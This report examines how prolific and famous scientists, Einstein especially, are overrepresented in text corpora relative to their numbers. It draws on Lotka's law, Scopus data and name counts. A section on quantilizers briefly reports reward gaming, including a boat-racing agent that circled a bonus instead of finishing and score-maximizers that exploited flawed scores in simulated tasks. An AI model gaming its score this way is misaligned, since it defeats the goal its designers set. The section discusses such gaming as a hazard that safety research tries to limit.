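# Overrepresentation of eminent scientists in text corpora relative to their headcount

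## Weighting scientists by headcount and by text

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word across very large collections of documents, which include much of the scientific record and the textbooks, encyclopaedia entries and popular articles that explain it. A trained model can produce text resembling any of these. If a model imitates human science, how often does it imitate the best work?

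If one scientist in ten million does work that transforms a field, a model that imitated a scientist picked at random would produce such work at most once in ten million attempts. But training data consists of documents, and scientists differ enormously in how many they write. A physicist with 300 papers supplies 300 times as many as a physicist with one, and a widely discussed physicist also reaches the model through documents that other people wrote. A headcount may therefore badly understate how much of a model's scientific text traces back to exceptional scientists, or overstate it if they happened to write little.

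### Ten scientists, three priors

In a hypothetical population of ten scientists, A to J, A wrote 20 documents, B eight, C three, D and E two each, and F to J one each, for a total of 40. J's document is a monograph of 210,000 tokens, and the other 39 documents are 10,000 tokens each. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of one.

A prior here is the probability distribution over a model's outputs before any prompt or selection changes it. In a *person-weighted prior*, every scientist counts equally, however much they published. In a *document-weighted prior*, every document counts equally, so prolific and much-discussed scientists count for more. In a *token-weighted prior*, every token counts equally, so longer documents count for more.

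| Scientist | Documents | Tokens | Person-weighted | Document-weighted | Token-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 200,000 | 10% | 50% | 33.3% |
| B | 8 | 80,000 | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
| C | 3 | 30,000 | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| D, E (each) | 2 | 20,000 | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| F, G, H, I (each) | 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| J | 1 | 210,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 35% |

J has a quarter of an average scientist's weight by documents but more weight than anyone else by tokens, so the two text weightings can rank scientists differently. Next-word training comes closest to the token-weighted prior, because training scores the model on every token and long documents contain more of them. The match is not exact, though. When starting a new document with no prompt, a model that had learned this corpus perfectly would begin J's monograph only once in 40 tries on average, because a monograph has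 just one beginning, however long it is.

Now the general formula. Write t_i for the amount of text belonging to scientist i, t̄ for the mean amount per scientist, and N for the number of scientists. The scientist's share of the text is t_i / (N t̄), and their share of the headcount is 1/N. The *overrepresentation factor* is the share of the text divided by the share of the headcount:

overrepresentation factor = [t_i / (N t̄)] ÷ [1/N] = t_i / t̄

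N cancels, so the factor is a scientist's output divided by the mean output. Counted by documents, the mean is four, A's factor is 5 and J's is 0.25. Counted by tokens, the mean is 60,000 and J's factor rises to 3.5. Anyone who wrote less than the mean has a factor below 1. When output is very unequal, that includes most people, as with eight of these ten, counted by documents. A transformative scientist who published little, and about whom others wrote little, would also have a factor below 1, so weighting by text would make that person's work less likely to be sampled than weighting by headcount would.

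Averages change too. Pick a scientist at random and the expected number of documents is 4. Pick a document at random, look up its author, and the expected number of documents by that author is 12.15. The reason is that A's name comes up on half of all draws. In symbols, the author of a randomly drawn document has expected output

Σ [t_i / (N t̄)] × t_i = E[t²] / E[t]

and not E[t]. For the ten scientists that is 48.6 / 4. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling, and it also explains why the average student sits in a larger class than the average class. The excess over the plain mean equals the variance of output divided by the mean, so ten scientists with four documents each would show no gap at all. Real output is a long way from equal: by Lotka's law, a rough regularity from the 1920s, the number of authors falls off as the square of the number of papers. Still, the 12.15 measures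 volume. It carries over to quality only so far as the people who write most also do the best work.

### What to count, and over whom

Both shares in the factor have to refer to the same population. Suppose the ten scientists live in a town with 990 other people, who have written 3,960 letters, sermons and newspaper columns. A wrote 50% of the town's scientific documents and makes up 0.1% of its inhabitants. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 500, which is meaningless because the numerator leaves out 990 people whom the denominator includes. A wrote 20 of the town's 4,000 documents, or 0.5%, so the correct factor over the whole town is 5. (This equals the factor among scientists only because the other townspeople in this example also average four documents each.) The error grows with realistic population sizes. A physicist who wrote 1% of the text in a field of 100,000 people has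 a factor of 1,000 within the field. Dividing the same 1% by the physicist's share of eight billion humans gives 80 million.

A second choice is which documents to count as a scientist's. The scientists themselves wrote the 40 documents above. Suppose F's single paper becomes famous and outsiders write 40 more documents explaining it. If those count as F's, F has 41 of 80 documents and a factor of about 5.1, ahead of the prolific A, whose factor drops to 2.5. The corpus contains no more first-rate science than before, because the 40 new documents are *restatement*, text that repeats or explains a known result without producing a new one. A model trained on them will very likely describe F's discovery well and mention F often. But it may be no more likely to produce the next discovery of that quality, and a factor that mixes the two kinds of text can't show whether it is.

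### Why rarity matters to a quantilizer

Anyone who wants excellent science from an imitative model has to select for it, for instance by drawing many outputs, scoring them and keeping a good one. A known risk is that the outputs with the very highest scores tend to benefit from flaws in the scoring. For example, a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle a single bonus forever and never finished the race.

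Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, proposed the quantilizer as a remedy in a 2016 workshop paper. A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution*, the distribution of ordinary, trusted outputs that a system samples from before any selection. It ranks the outputs by a score and returns a random one from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that always takes the top-scoring output the base distribution contains.

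Its safety comes from a piece of arithmetic. To quantilize, a system discards the bottom of the distribution and scales up the probability of everything that remains, so that the total is 1 again. The scaling can't be larger than 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the property as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D(a) is the probability of output a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an output, the harm that the score misses, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

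E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q

so the expected cost rises at most 1/q-fold. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts the result in numbers, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much in expectation as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Among strategies that keep expected cost under such a limit, quantilizing is the best available.

The condition on c matters because the guarantee fails if outputs can carry unlimited hidden benefits. A base distribution could then look harmless on average only because large benefits offset disasters. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits have an upper limit, but it weakens as that limit rises. This is a problem for transformative science, whose benefits are often large and seldom included in anyone's score beforehand. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.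 If a system quantilizes separately at each step, the factors of 1/q multiply, so three steps at q = 0.1 can make a sequence 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

The inequality applies equally to terrible outputs and brilliant ones. Call the small fraction of outputs as good as the work of the most transformative scientists the *tail*, and let p be its probability under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer returns a tail output with probability at most p/q. If p is one in ten million, a 0.01-quantilizer reaches the tail at most once in 100,000 tries, even with a flawless score. To reach it reliably, q has to fall to about p, where the bound allows expected cost to rise ten-million-fold. A bound that loose gives little assurance unless the base distribution was already extraordinarily safe. The value of p therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on whether the base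 distribution weights scientists by person or by text. A separate calculation is needed to show how far a realistic change of weighting moves the bound.

Language models can supply base distributions. Nobody can write down the distribution of things a sensible person would do, but a model trained on human text approximates it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post from the AI alignment community, describes the obvious method, which is to sample from the model n times and return the output with the highest score. This behaves roughly like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so reaching a one-in-ten-million output takes about ten million samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. One commenter on the post considers that trade-off fairly unimportant compared with a plainer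 problem, that the training text may not be safe in the first place. This objection has some force here, since not everything that scientists and their commentators have published can be trusted.

Experiments give the method mixed support. Carey built three simulated control tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot, a pinball table) in which the score deliberately differed from the true goal. In all three, agents that maximized the score exploited the difference and did badly on the true goal, and quantilizers outperformed them. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly outperformed plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the systems had only samples from the base distribution to learn from. The pinball data came to 380 recorded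 games, so the top 1% was only about four games. A dataset of that size would contain no examples from a one-in-ten-million tail.

### How many scientists there are

Estimating p requires a headcount, and the available headcounts differ by a factor of more than ten. UNESCO's 2021 science report put the number of scientists in 2018 at 8.8 million, up 13.7% in four years, according to the research policy news outlet Science|Business. More recent United Nations figures give 1,420 researchers per million inhabitants in 2022, up from 1,137 in 2015, which amounts to about 11 million researchers in a world population of about eight billion.

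These are counts of working time. Our World in Data (2025) explains in its notes to the UNESCO series that a full-time equivalent is the hours actually spent on research and development divided by the hours people conventionally work, so two lecturers who each give half their time to research count as one researcher. *How many Researchers are there in the World* (Haak, Ayan and Ginther, 2021) gives two possible counts, 14 million full-time equivalents or 97 million people who do research and development as a primary or secondary part of their job. The person-weighted prior counts people, so the larger figure suits it better, although many of those 97 million presumably never publish.

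Bibliographic databases instead count the people named on publications. OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, groups the author names printed on papers into profiles, each meant to represent one person. OpenAlex's *Authors Overview* gives a count of 103,200,141 at the top of the page and "over 120 million" in the text below. Such counts include the dead and anyone who has co-authored even one paper. They also include mistakes, because software has to determine whether "J. Smith" and "John A. Smith" are the same person. When OpenAlex rebuilt its profiles, the total fell from 127 million to 92 million, which OpenAlex described as "still probably a bit high".

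Errors of this kind directly change the overrepresentation factor. If the total amount of text stays the same and the number of profiles falls from 127 million to 92 million, the mean text per profile rises by 38%, and the factor of an author whose list of works hasn't changed falls by about 28%. Splitting one prolific person into two profiles also lowers that person's factor. If half of A's papers in the toy population were assigned to a spurious eleventh scientist, A's factor would be 2.75 instead of 5.

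The population has to include dead scientists, because most of the scientists whom people call transformative are dead. Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that seven of every eight scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. This follows from steady exponential growth. If the cumulative number of scientists doubles every 15 years, it doubles three times in 45 years, so only an eighth of the total predates that span. Growth has probably slowed since. UNESCO's figure of 13.7% growth in four years corresponds to a doubling time of about 22 years, and had that rate always held, the living would make up roughly three-quarters of the total. On either figure, the dead add at most about a third to the living headcount.

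The rest of this report uses an assumed rate of one transformative scientist in ten million, which nobody has measured. That rate implies about one such person among the 11 million full-time equivalents at work today, and ten among the 100 million author profiles in the whole published record. The rate depends on how strictly "transformative" is defined. Counting a thousand names in the published record would make it one in 100,000, while counting only Newton, Darwin and Einstein would make it about one in 33 million. Those two rates differ by a factor of more than 300 solely because of the definition.

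The assumed figure of one in ten million also counts people, while the tail consists of outputs. Even transformative scientists write mostly ordinary papers, letters and reviews. If one in twenty of such a scientist's documents belongs in the tail, a person-weighted prior puts the tail at one in 200 million documents. If the corpus overrepresents documents written by these scientists by a factor of 20, the tail would be one in ten million documents.

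## The small core of authors behind much of the scientific literature

An overrepresentation factor can only be large if some people publish far more than the average, and bibliometricians have been measuring how much more for a century. In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka went through two indexes and counted the entries under each name. From the index to *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916, which covered nearly all current work in chemistry, he took the 6,891 authors whose names began with A or B. From a book by Felix Auerbach, which listed only outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900, he took all 1,325 people. Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, found nearly the same pattern in both:

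authors with n papers ≈ (authors with one paper) / n²

For every 100 authors with a single paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The fractions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to π²/6, so one-paper authors should make up 6/π² of the total, or 61%. Lotka found 57.9% in the chemistry index and 59.2% in Auerbach's tables.

### Lotka's law in numbers

The standard illustration of Lotka's law starts with 100 authors who wrote one paper each, rounds the number of authors at each level of output to a whole number, and stops at ten papers per author. This gives 155 authors and 294 papers, a mean of 1.9 papers per author.

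| Articles per author | Authors | Articles in total | Overrepresentation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 2.64 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 3.16 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 3.69 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.27 |

The most prolific author makes up 0.65% of all authors but wrote 3.4% of the articles, 5.3 times a proportional share. The 100 authors with one paper each make up 65% of all authors and wrote 34% of the articles. Because of size-biased sampling, a randomly drawn article's author has written 3.4 articles on average, while a randomly drawn author has written 1.9.

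These are modest gaps, but they are modest partly because the table stops at ten. The formula predicts another nine or ten authors above that level, about 6% of everyone. They drop out of the table because the expected number at 11 papers, at 12 papers and so on is always less than one person. Leaving them out matters a great deal. With k one-paper authors, there are k/n² authors at level n, so they write k/n articles between them and add k/n² × n² = k to the sum of squared outputs. If the most prolific author has m papers, the author of a random article therefore has an expected output of

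m / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For m = 10 this is 3.4, and for m = 100 it is 19. The denominator grows very slowly, so the result depends mainly on how many papers the most prolific authors write.

Lotka's chemists had 22,934 index entries, an average of 3.3 per author, and the 6% of authors with more than ten entries accounted for 43% of the total. Lotka's full table implies that a randomly chosen entry belonged to an author with 20.9 entries on average. The Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden alone had 346, or 104 times the average per author. Without him, the average for a randomly chosen entry would fall from 20.9 to 15.9.

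Lotka excluded the most prolific authors when he fitted his law, stopping at 30 entries per author for chemistry and 17 for physics because the numbers beyond those points fluctuated too much. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, calculate that this removed 17% of the chemistry entries and 13% of the physics entries. They also point out that he got his exponents, 1.888 for chemistry and 2.021 for physics, by fitting a straight line to a plot with logarithmic axes, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable. These problems matter little for most uses of a rough regularity, but the exclusion matters for an overrepresentation factor because the excluded chemistry entries belonged to 71 people, 1% of the authors, with an average factor of about 16.

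The exponent also varies by field. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) fitted an exponent of 2.84 to the literature on artificial intelligence. That gives one ten-paper author for every 692 one-paper authors, compared with one for every 100 under Lotka's law. It is doubtful how far such results can be compared. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, judged most tests of the law incomparable and inconclusive because researchers had used such different methods.

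### Price's square-root law

In *Little Science, Big Science*, Derek de Solla Price made the bolder claim that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field with 100 authors, ten would write half of the papers. If this held, weighting by document would concentrate most of all in large fields, where the square root is a smaller share of the total number of authors.

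The 155 authors above don't fit it. The square root of 155 is about 12, and the top 12 authors wrote 82 of the 294 articles, or 28%. Lotka's own counts don't fit it either.

| Population | Authors | Square root | Share of papers or entries by that many top authors | Authors needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard illustration | 155 | 12 | 28% | 32 (21%) |
| Lotka, chemistry | 6,891 | 83 | 18% | about 600 (9%) |
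| Lotka, physics | 1,325 | 36 | 22% | about 180 (14%) |

Egghe and Rousseau (1986), in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law*, showed that whether Price's law follows from Lotka's depends on how many papers the most prolific author has written. Under Lotka's law, Price's law holds closely only if the top author has written as many papers as there are one-paper authors. Among Lotka's chemists that would be 3,991 entries in ten years, more than one a day. If output instead stops at the level where Lotka's formula expects exactly one person, as in the table of 155, half of the papers come from roughly the top N^0.75 authors, where N is the number of authors. That is far more people than Price's N^0.5. (The 0.75 is an approximation for large N. For Lotka's chemists the exponent is about 0.72.) Textbooks sometimes present the two laws as one, and *A Review of Theory and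 Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) repeats that Price's law can be derived from Lotka's.

Price's law fails, and the primary tests suggest that real data are less skewed than he predicted, although some encyclopaedia accounts say they are more skewed. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, constructed a probability distribution that satisfies the law exactly and found no empirical support for it as a model of how much scientists publish. In recent studies of single fields, the most prolific authors' share of papers also falls well short of half. For research on online medical consultation, Price's law predicts that 121 of the 14,660 authors wrote half of the papers. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* reports that 309 authors, more than twice as many, contributed to only about 24%. Among 968 researchers in *Knowledge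 Mapping of Enterprise Network Research in China*, the top 20 accounted for 20.7% of the papers. Nobody else had more than three, so the top 31, the square root of 968, can't have had more than about 26%. In *Dispersion and Disparity*, a survey of research on climate communication, the 16 authors with at least three papers accounted for 5.7%.

Such studies of single fields probably understate concentration, because a search on a narrow topic finds only part of what each person wrote. But the law is no more accurate for the literature as a whole.

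### Authors who publish every year

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, used Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, to find people who published every year from 1996 to 2011. Of the 15,153,100 author profiles with at least one item in that period, only 150,608, just under 1%, had at least one in each of the 16 years. Members of this core wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of the 25.8 million items and 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

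Under Price's law, just 3,893 people would have written half of those 25.8 million items, which is about 3,300 each, or 200 a year for 16 years. Even an author at the 99th percentile of the core had only 528.

Core authors had 122.7 items each and everyone else 4.9, so the mean over all profiles was about 6.1 and the core's factor was about 20. This means that 1% of the authors held about 20% of the author slots on papers. Dividing 41.7% by 1% would give a factor of 42, which is too high because the 41.7% counts a paper by one core author and four outsiders entirely for the core. The factor of 20 matches the one in the earlier example about the tail, but here it is an average over 150,000 people. At the assumed rate of one transformative scientist in ten million, the whole database would contain one or two, who could be inside or outside the core.

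Errors in the profiles would change these numbers somewhat. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 core profiles by hand, and each belonged to a single person. Of 20 profiles outside the core, 13 had no errors, two belonged to people who also had other profiles, and five had names too common to be sure. As with OpenAlex, merging split profiles would lower the factor, so the true value may be a little under 20.

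The figures on highly cited papers are the best evidence here that volume and quality go together. Papers with a core author were nine times as likely as others to pass 1,000 citations (about one in 3,900, against one in 36,500). Some of this gap comes from the counting method, since a paper with 50 authors has 50 chances to include someone from the core. Large collaborations may also attract more citations. Success also brings grants and assistants, which make it easier to publish every year. When Ioannidis and colleagues compared authors with the same number of papers, core authors still had higher citation counts among those with more than 50 papers. Below 50, they did no better than authors who had missed a single year.

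A thousand citations is also a low bar for identifying transformative papers. One paper in 8,100 reached it, but papers at that level often describe a method or review a field, which can make them very useful without being transformative.

### Citations are concentrated too

Another approach is to rank scientists by how often others cite them. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, found that the most-cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. Over the same years the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*, the sample covered 25,986,133 articles by 4,042,612 authors in the natural and medical sciences. It had about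 as many papers as the Scopus study but about a quarter as many authors, so its top 1%, roughly 40,000 people, is a different group from the continuously publishing core.

If these scientists were weighted by citations, the elite's overrepresentation factor would have risen from 14 to 21, but they may not have written a larger share of the literature. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) notes that the elite's impact per paper did not increase, and neither did their productivity in fractional counts, which divide the credit for a paper among its authors. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that they published at a higher rate, and suggests that growing teams may let senior researchers collect more of the citations. These findings are compatible if the elite put their names on more papers but contributed less to each.

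Concentration also depends on whether one ranks people or papers. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023) explains that the two can differ because authors vary in productivity and co-authorship patterns change. One author's single famous paper may have as many citations as another's 200 moderately cited papers combined.

Newer measurements don't extend the series. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026) examines the top 1% within eight universities, but it leaves out anyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracts 500 from everyone else's count. This excludes most ordinary scientists, so a top-1% share within the remaining group can't be compared with Nielsen and Andersen's 21%.

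### Prolific authors and transformative ones

None of these counts measures transformative work directly. Auerbach's tables come closest, since he included only contributions he considered outstanding. Their distribution of entries per person is nearly the same as the chemistry index's, with a mean of 2.6 and two people with 48 each, about 19 times the mean. So important contributions, or at least those that one historian of physics chose, also come disproportionately from a few people. Lotka's table doesn't include names, so it can't show whether the same few people wrote the most papers.

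Gregor Mendel is eminent despite having published little. He reported the pea experiments that founded genetics in one paper in 1866 and published just one more on plant hybrids, about hawkweeds. An author with two entries in Lotka's chemistry index would have a factor of 0.6. Abderhalden, whose factor is 104, would turn up 173 times as often as such an author in a random draw of entries. If every transformative scientist had published like Mendel, weighting by document instead of by person would shrink the tail by 40%.

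Abderhalden, the chemist with the largest document weight in Lotka's sample, has a mixed record. The encyclopaedia entry *Abderhalden, Emil* credits him with important work on the composition of peptides, the short chains from which proteins are built, but adds that the "defense enzymes" he believed he had detected proved a mistake. Deichmann and Müller-Hill were harsher and titled their 1998 article in *Nature* *The fraud of Abderhalden's enzymes*. Weighting by volume boosts his real advances and his work on nonexistent enzymes equally.

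It is also unclear how much of this text Abderhalden wrote. Lotka gave all the credit for a joint paper to its senior author, and he warned in a footnote that totals like 346 were not the work of one person unassisted. An author's factor can depend heavily on the rule for assigning credit. For example, a laboratory head might have ten students who each write two papers with the head as co-author. If every author gets full credit, the head has 20 papers, each student has two, and the head's factor is 5.5. Splitting the credit for each paper equally gives the same factor. Lotka's rule gives the head all 20 papers and a factor of 11. If the students wrote all the text, the head's factor by text written is zero.

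Full and split credit give different results when teams differ in size. A physics paper with 1,000 authors adds one document to the corpus but, under full credit, 1,000 papers to the combined total. Splitting the credit keeps the total equal to the number of documents, so it fits the document-weighted prior better. It still doesn't show who drafted the text, which is a particular problem for the most prolific authors. An author at the 99th percentile of the core published 528 items, or one every 11 days for 16 years, and 3,269 people published at least ten items every year. Few people could write papers at that pace alone, so less prolific colleagues probably wrote a good part of the text under the most prolific names.

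## Einstein: text he wrote and text written about him

Albert Einstein published most of his papers alone, so he probably wrote a much larger share of the text under his name than today's most prolific scientists write of theirs. But in a language model's training data, most of the text that mentions him was written by other people. Nobody has fully counted the text he wrote or the text written about him, so the estimates below depend on several assumptions.

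### The text he wrote

Einstein is one of roughly 100 million author profiles in the published record, which makes his share of all researchers 0.01 per million.

Einstein's overrepresentation factor is his word count divided by the average author's. In the Scopus study of the continuously publishing core, the average was 1.7 items per author when credit for each paper was split among its co-authors. If that ratio held for the whole record, 100 million authors would have produced 170 million documents. At an assumed 4,000 words per document, they would have written 680 billion words, an average of 6,800 each.

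Biographers usually credit Einstein with about 300 scientific papers. If they average 4,000 words, they contain 1.2 million words in total, or 1.8 words per million words of scientific text, which gives an overrepresentation factor of 176. Some of his best-known papers were much shorter (the 1905 paper that introduced mass-energy equivalence is three pages long), so a low estimate might assume an average of 2,000 words, which gives a factor of 88.

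A high estimate includes letters, books, reprints and translations. The Einstein Papers Project at Caltech has printed 700 of his writings and more than 4,500 letters by and to him, in 17 volumes that run to the end of 1930. According to the project's *What We Do*, the finished series will hold over 14,000 documents. If half of them are letters he wrote, at 300 words each, and his books and speeches add 700,000 words, the total with his papers is 4 million words. If reprints and translations multiply that by five, he has 20 million words and an overrepresentation factor of about 2,900. Four-fifths of those words would come from the reprints and translations, which contain no new ideas.

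The project's database has over 90,000 records of manuscripts and correspondence, but offers full-text search for only 2,000 digitized items. The public text used to train a model probably includes little of the rest.

The average of 1.7 items per author may be too low, because the Scopus data cover only 16 years and many careers last longer. If the average were three, every factor in this estimate would fall by 43%.

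### The text about him

*The citation impact outside references* (Marx and Cardona) reports that a Google Scholar search for "Einstein" returned 498,000 results in late 2006. *Long live the scientists* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives Google Scholar's total size as about 91 million items in July 2015. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.55%. The true share in 2006 was higher, because the database was smaller then. But many of the results have little to do with Einstein, such as papers on Bose–Einstein condensates or by staff at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York. A central guess is that 0.25% of scholarly documents discuss him or his work by name.

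The overrepresentation factor should be calculated from Einstein's share of words, not directly from that 0.25%. Dividing 0.25% by his share of researchers gives 250,000, but this method would count a paper that names 50 scientists 50 times, and everyone's shares would add up to far more than 100%. If 1% of a document that names him is about him, or 40 words out of 4,000, he gets 25 words per million. This credits words to the person they discuss instead of the people who wrote them, as in the earlier example of F's famous paper.

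| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers, per million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Words he wrote, per million words of scientific text | 0.9 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Overrepresentation factor, text by him | 88 | 176 | 2,900 |
| Documents that discuss him by name | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Share of each such document spent on him | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Words about him, per million words of scientific text | 5 | 25 | 250 |
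| Overrepresentation factor, text about him | 500 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

By the central estimates, other people have written about 14 times as many words about Einstein as he wrote himself. The ranges for the two word counts overlap, so the ratio could be much smaller or larger. Even the low estimate for his own writing puts him far above the average overrepresentation factor of 20 for authors who publish every year.

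The table covers only scholarly text. Outside it, an even larger share of the text is about Einstein rather than by him. Marx and Cardona found 67 million Google results for "Einstein", or 135 for every result on Google Scholar. The ratio was 20 for the physicist Paul Dirac and 18 for C. V. Raman, who discovered an effect used throughout chemistry to identify materials. For "Schrödinger's cat" it was 592.

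### What counts of his name measure

In January 2011 the journal *Science* published its Science Hall of Fame, a ranking of scientists by how often their full names appeared in digitized books. John Bohannon of *Science* and Adrian Veres of Harvard compiled it from Google's scans and used Wikipedia biographies to decide who was a scientist. *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, by Michel, Shen and colleagues, describes the underlying collection, which holds about 4% of all books ever printed. The unit of fame is the darwin, the average yearly frequency of "Charles Darwin" in English-language books between 1839, when he turned 30, and 2000.

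Einstein scored 0.878 darwins, according to Headbomb's *The Science Hall of Fame* (2011). The philosophers John Dewey (1.753) and Bertrand Russell (1.500) scored higher, as did Sigmund Freud (1.293). Lewis Carroll, a mathematician best known for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, scored more than half as much as Einstein. Anna Freud, the psychoanalyst, scored more than twice as much as Louis Pasteur. The blog post *Science Hall of Fame* (2011) notes that few of the top 25 are famous for doing science.

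The ranking also differed between lists. Bohannon's article, as summarized in *darwin unit of scientific fame* (2011), put only Russell, Darwin and Einstein at half a darwin or more, while Headbomb's list from later that month has at least eight people above that level. The additions include Dewey and Freud, so the lists may differ because of who was counted as a scientist.

Bohannon's article also gives a way to convert darwins into a share of books. Darwin's full name appears in more than 2% of English-language books, as quoted in *How to be a Famous Scientist* (2011), so 0.878 darwins would correspond to just under 2%. This conversion is only approximate because it treats the frequency of a name as the share of books containing it.

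Wang and colleagues got lower figures by searching Google Books directly for Einstein's full name in 57 languages. They found it in 38,154 books from the 20th century and 149,169 from 2000 to 2015, equal to 0.26% and 1.0% of the size of the collection. Google could search only books that had a preview, so these shares are probably too low, and part of the apparent fourfold rise may be due to newer books having previews more often.

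Only about 28% of the books naming Einstein also mentioned the theory of relativity, and about 17% mentioned quantum theory, so a large share were evidently about something else. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate books by Einstein from books about him, although he could have written only a tiny fraction of the 187,000 books. Newton's name has been more common than Einstein's in British books throughout the past century, but Einstein's has been more common in American and German books since the middle or later part of the century.

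Misattributed quotations add to the mentions of Einstein without adding any of his thought. Many web pages, for example, credit him with saying that insanity means doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, though nobody has found the saying in his writings.

*Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (Eom, Aragón and colleagues, 2014) ranked people by applying PageRank, the method Google originally used to order web pages, to Wikipedia articles. An article scores highly if many other articles link to it, especially high-scoring ones. Across 24 language editions, Einstein came ninth among all historical figures. Each edition favours people from its own culture, and 47% of the top 100 in the English edition were born in the United States or Britain. In *Two-dimensional ranking of Wikipedia articles* (2010), Aristotle came first among physicists and Einstein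 second. When the ranking also counted outgoing links, Einstein came first, Nikola Tesla second and Newton fifth.

Counting Wikipedia language editions is simpler, but the count is easier to distort. In *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015), Einstein has biographies in 166 editions and the Chinese historian Huang Xianfan has 167. Enthusiasts may well have created short articles about Huang in many languages. On the dataset's second index, which also uses page views, Einstein ranks second among people born between 1850 and 1899, behind Adolf Hitler, and Huang isn't near the top. Steven Skiena and Charles Ward's book *Who's Bigger?* (2013) also combines several measures, including PageRank, article length and readership, as NCSE's *Ranking Darwin* explains. A combined index is harder to distort through any single measure, but all these indexes still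 measure interest in a person.

Counts from training data most closely reflect what a model learns from. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of people, places and other things occurred in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, a family of language models with public training data. For people, the counts had a rank correlation of 0.82 with Wikipedia page views (1 would mean an identical order).

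That figure overstates how well page views would predict Einstein's count. From a random sample of 5,000 people, Mozafari and colleagues kept only those with the 200 highest and 200 lowest counts. If page views put everyone in the correct half but ordered each half at random, the correlation would be 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.56 within the top 200 and zero within the bottom 200. Page views can therefore distinguish famous people from unknown ones, but they are a mediocre guide to how much more text Einstein has than another famous physicist.

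Such counts also miss a lot. Infini-gram, the tool that Mozafari and colleagues used, looks for exact sequences of tokens. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that it can miss a copy of a sentence because of a different punctuation mark or line break, so its counts are minimums. A search for "Albert Einstein" also misses "Einstein" alone. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) also found that small differences in capitalization changed the results when they searched two open corpora for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. Even so, average counts were near zero for papers cited at most four times and consistently higher for papers cited more than 128 times.

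### Why the text keeps growing

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton argued that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for their contributions, while little-known scientists get too little for comparable work. The effect is strongest when scientists work together or discover the same thing independently. Merton also argued that work by famous authors spreads faster because scientists can't keep up with everything in their field and use familiar names to choose what to read.

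Suppose one scientist has 90 mentions and another has 10, and each new document names one of them with a probability proportional to the mentions each already has. After 1,000 more documents, the expected totals are 990 and 110. The expected gap has grown from 80 to 880, but the famous scientist's expected share is still 90%. That share would keep rising only if fame attracted mentions more than proportionally.

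If the same process starts with two equally good scientists who have one mention each, every long-run split of the mentions is equally likely, so half the time one of them ends up with at least three-quarters. Early luck alone can produce a large difference, which is a good reason not to treat the amount of text about someone as a measure of their ability.

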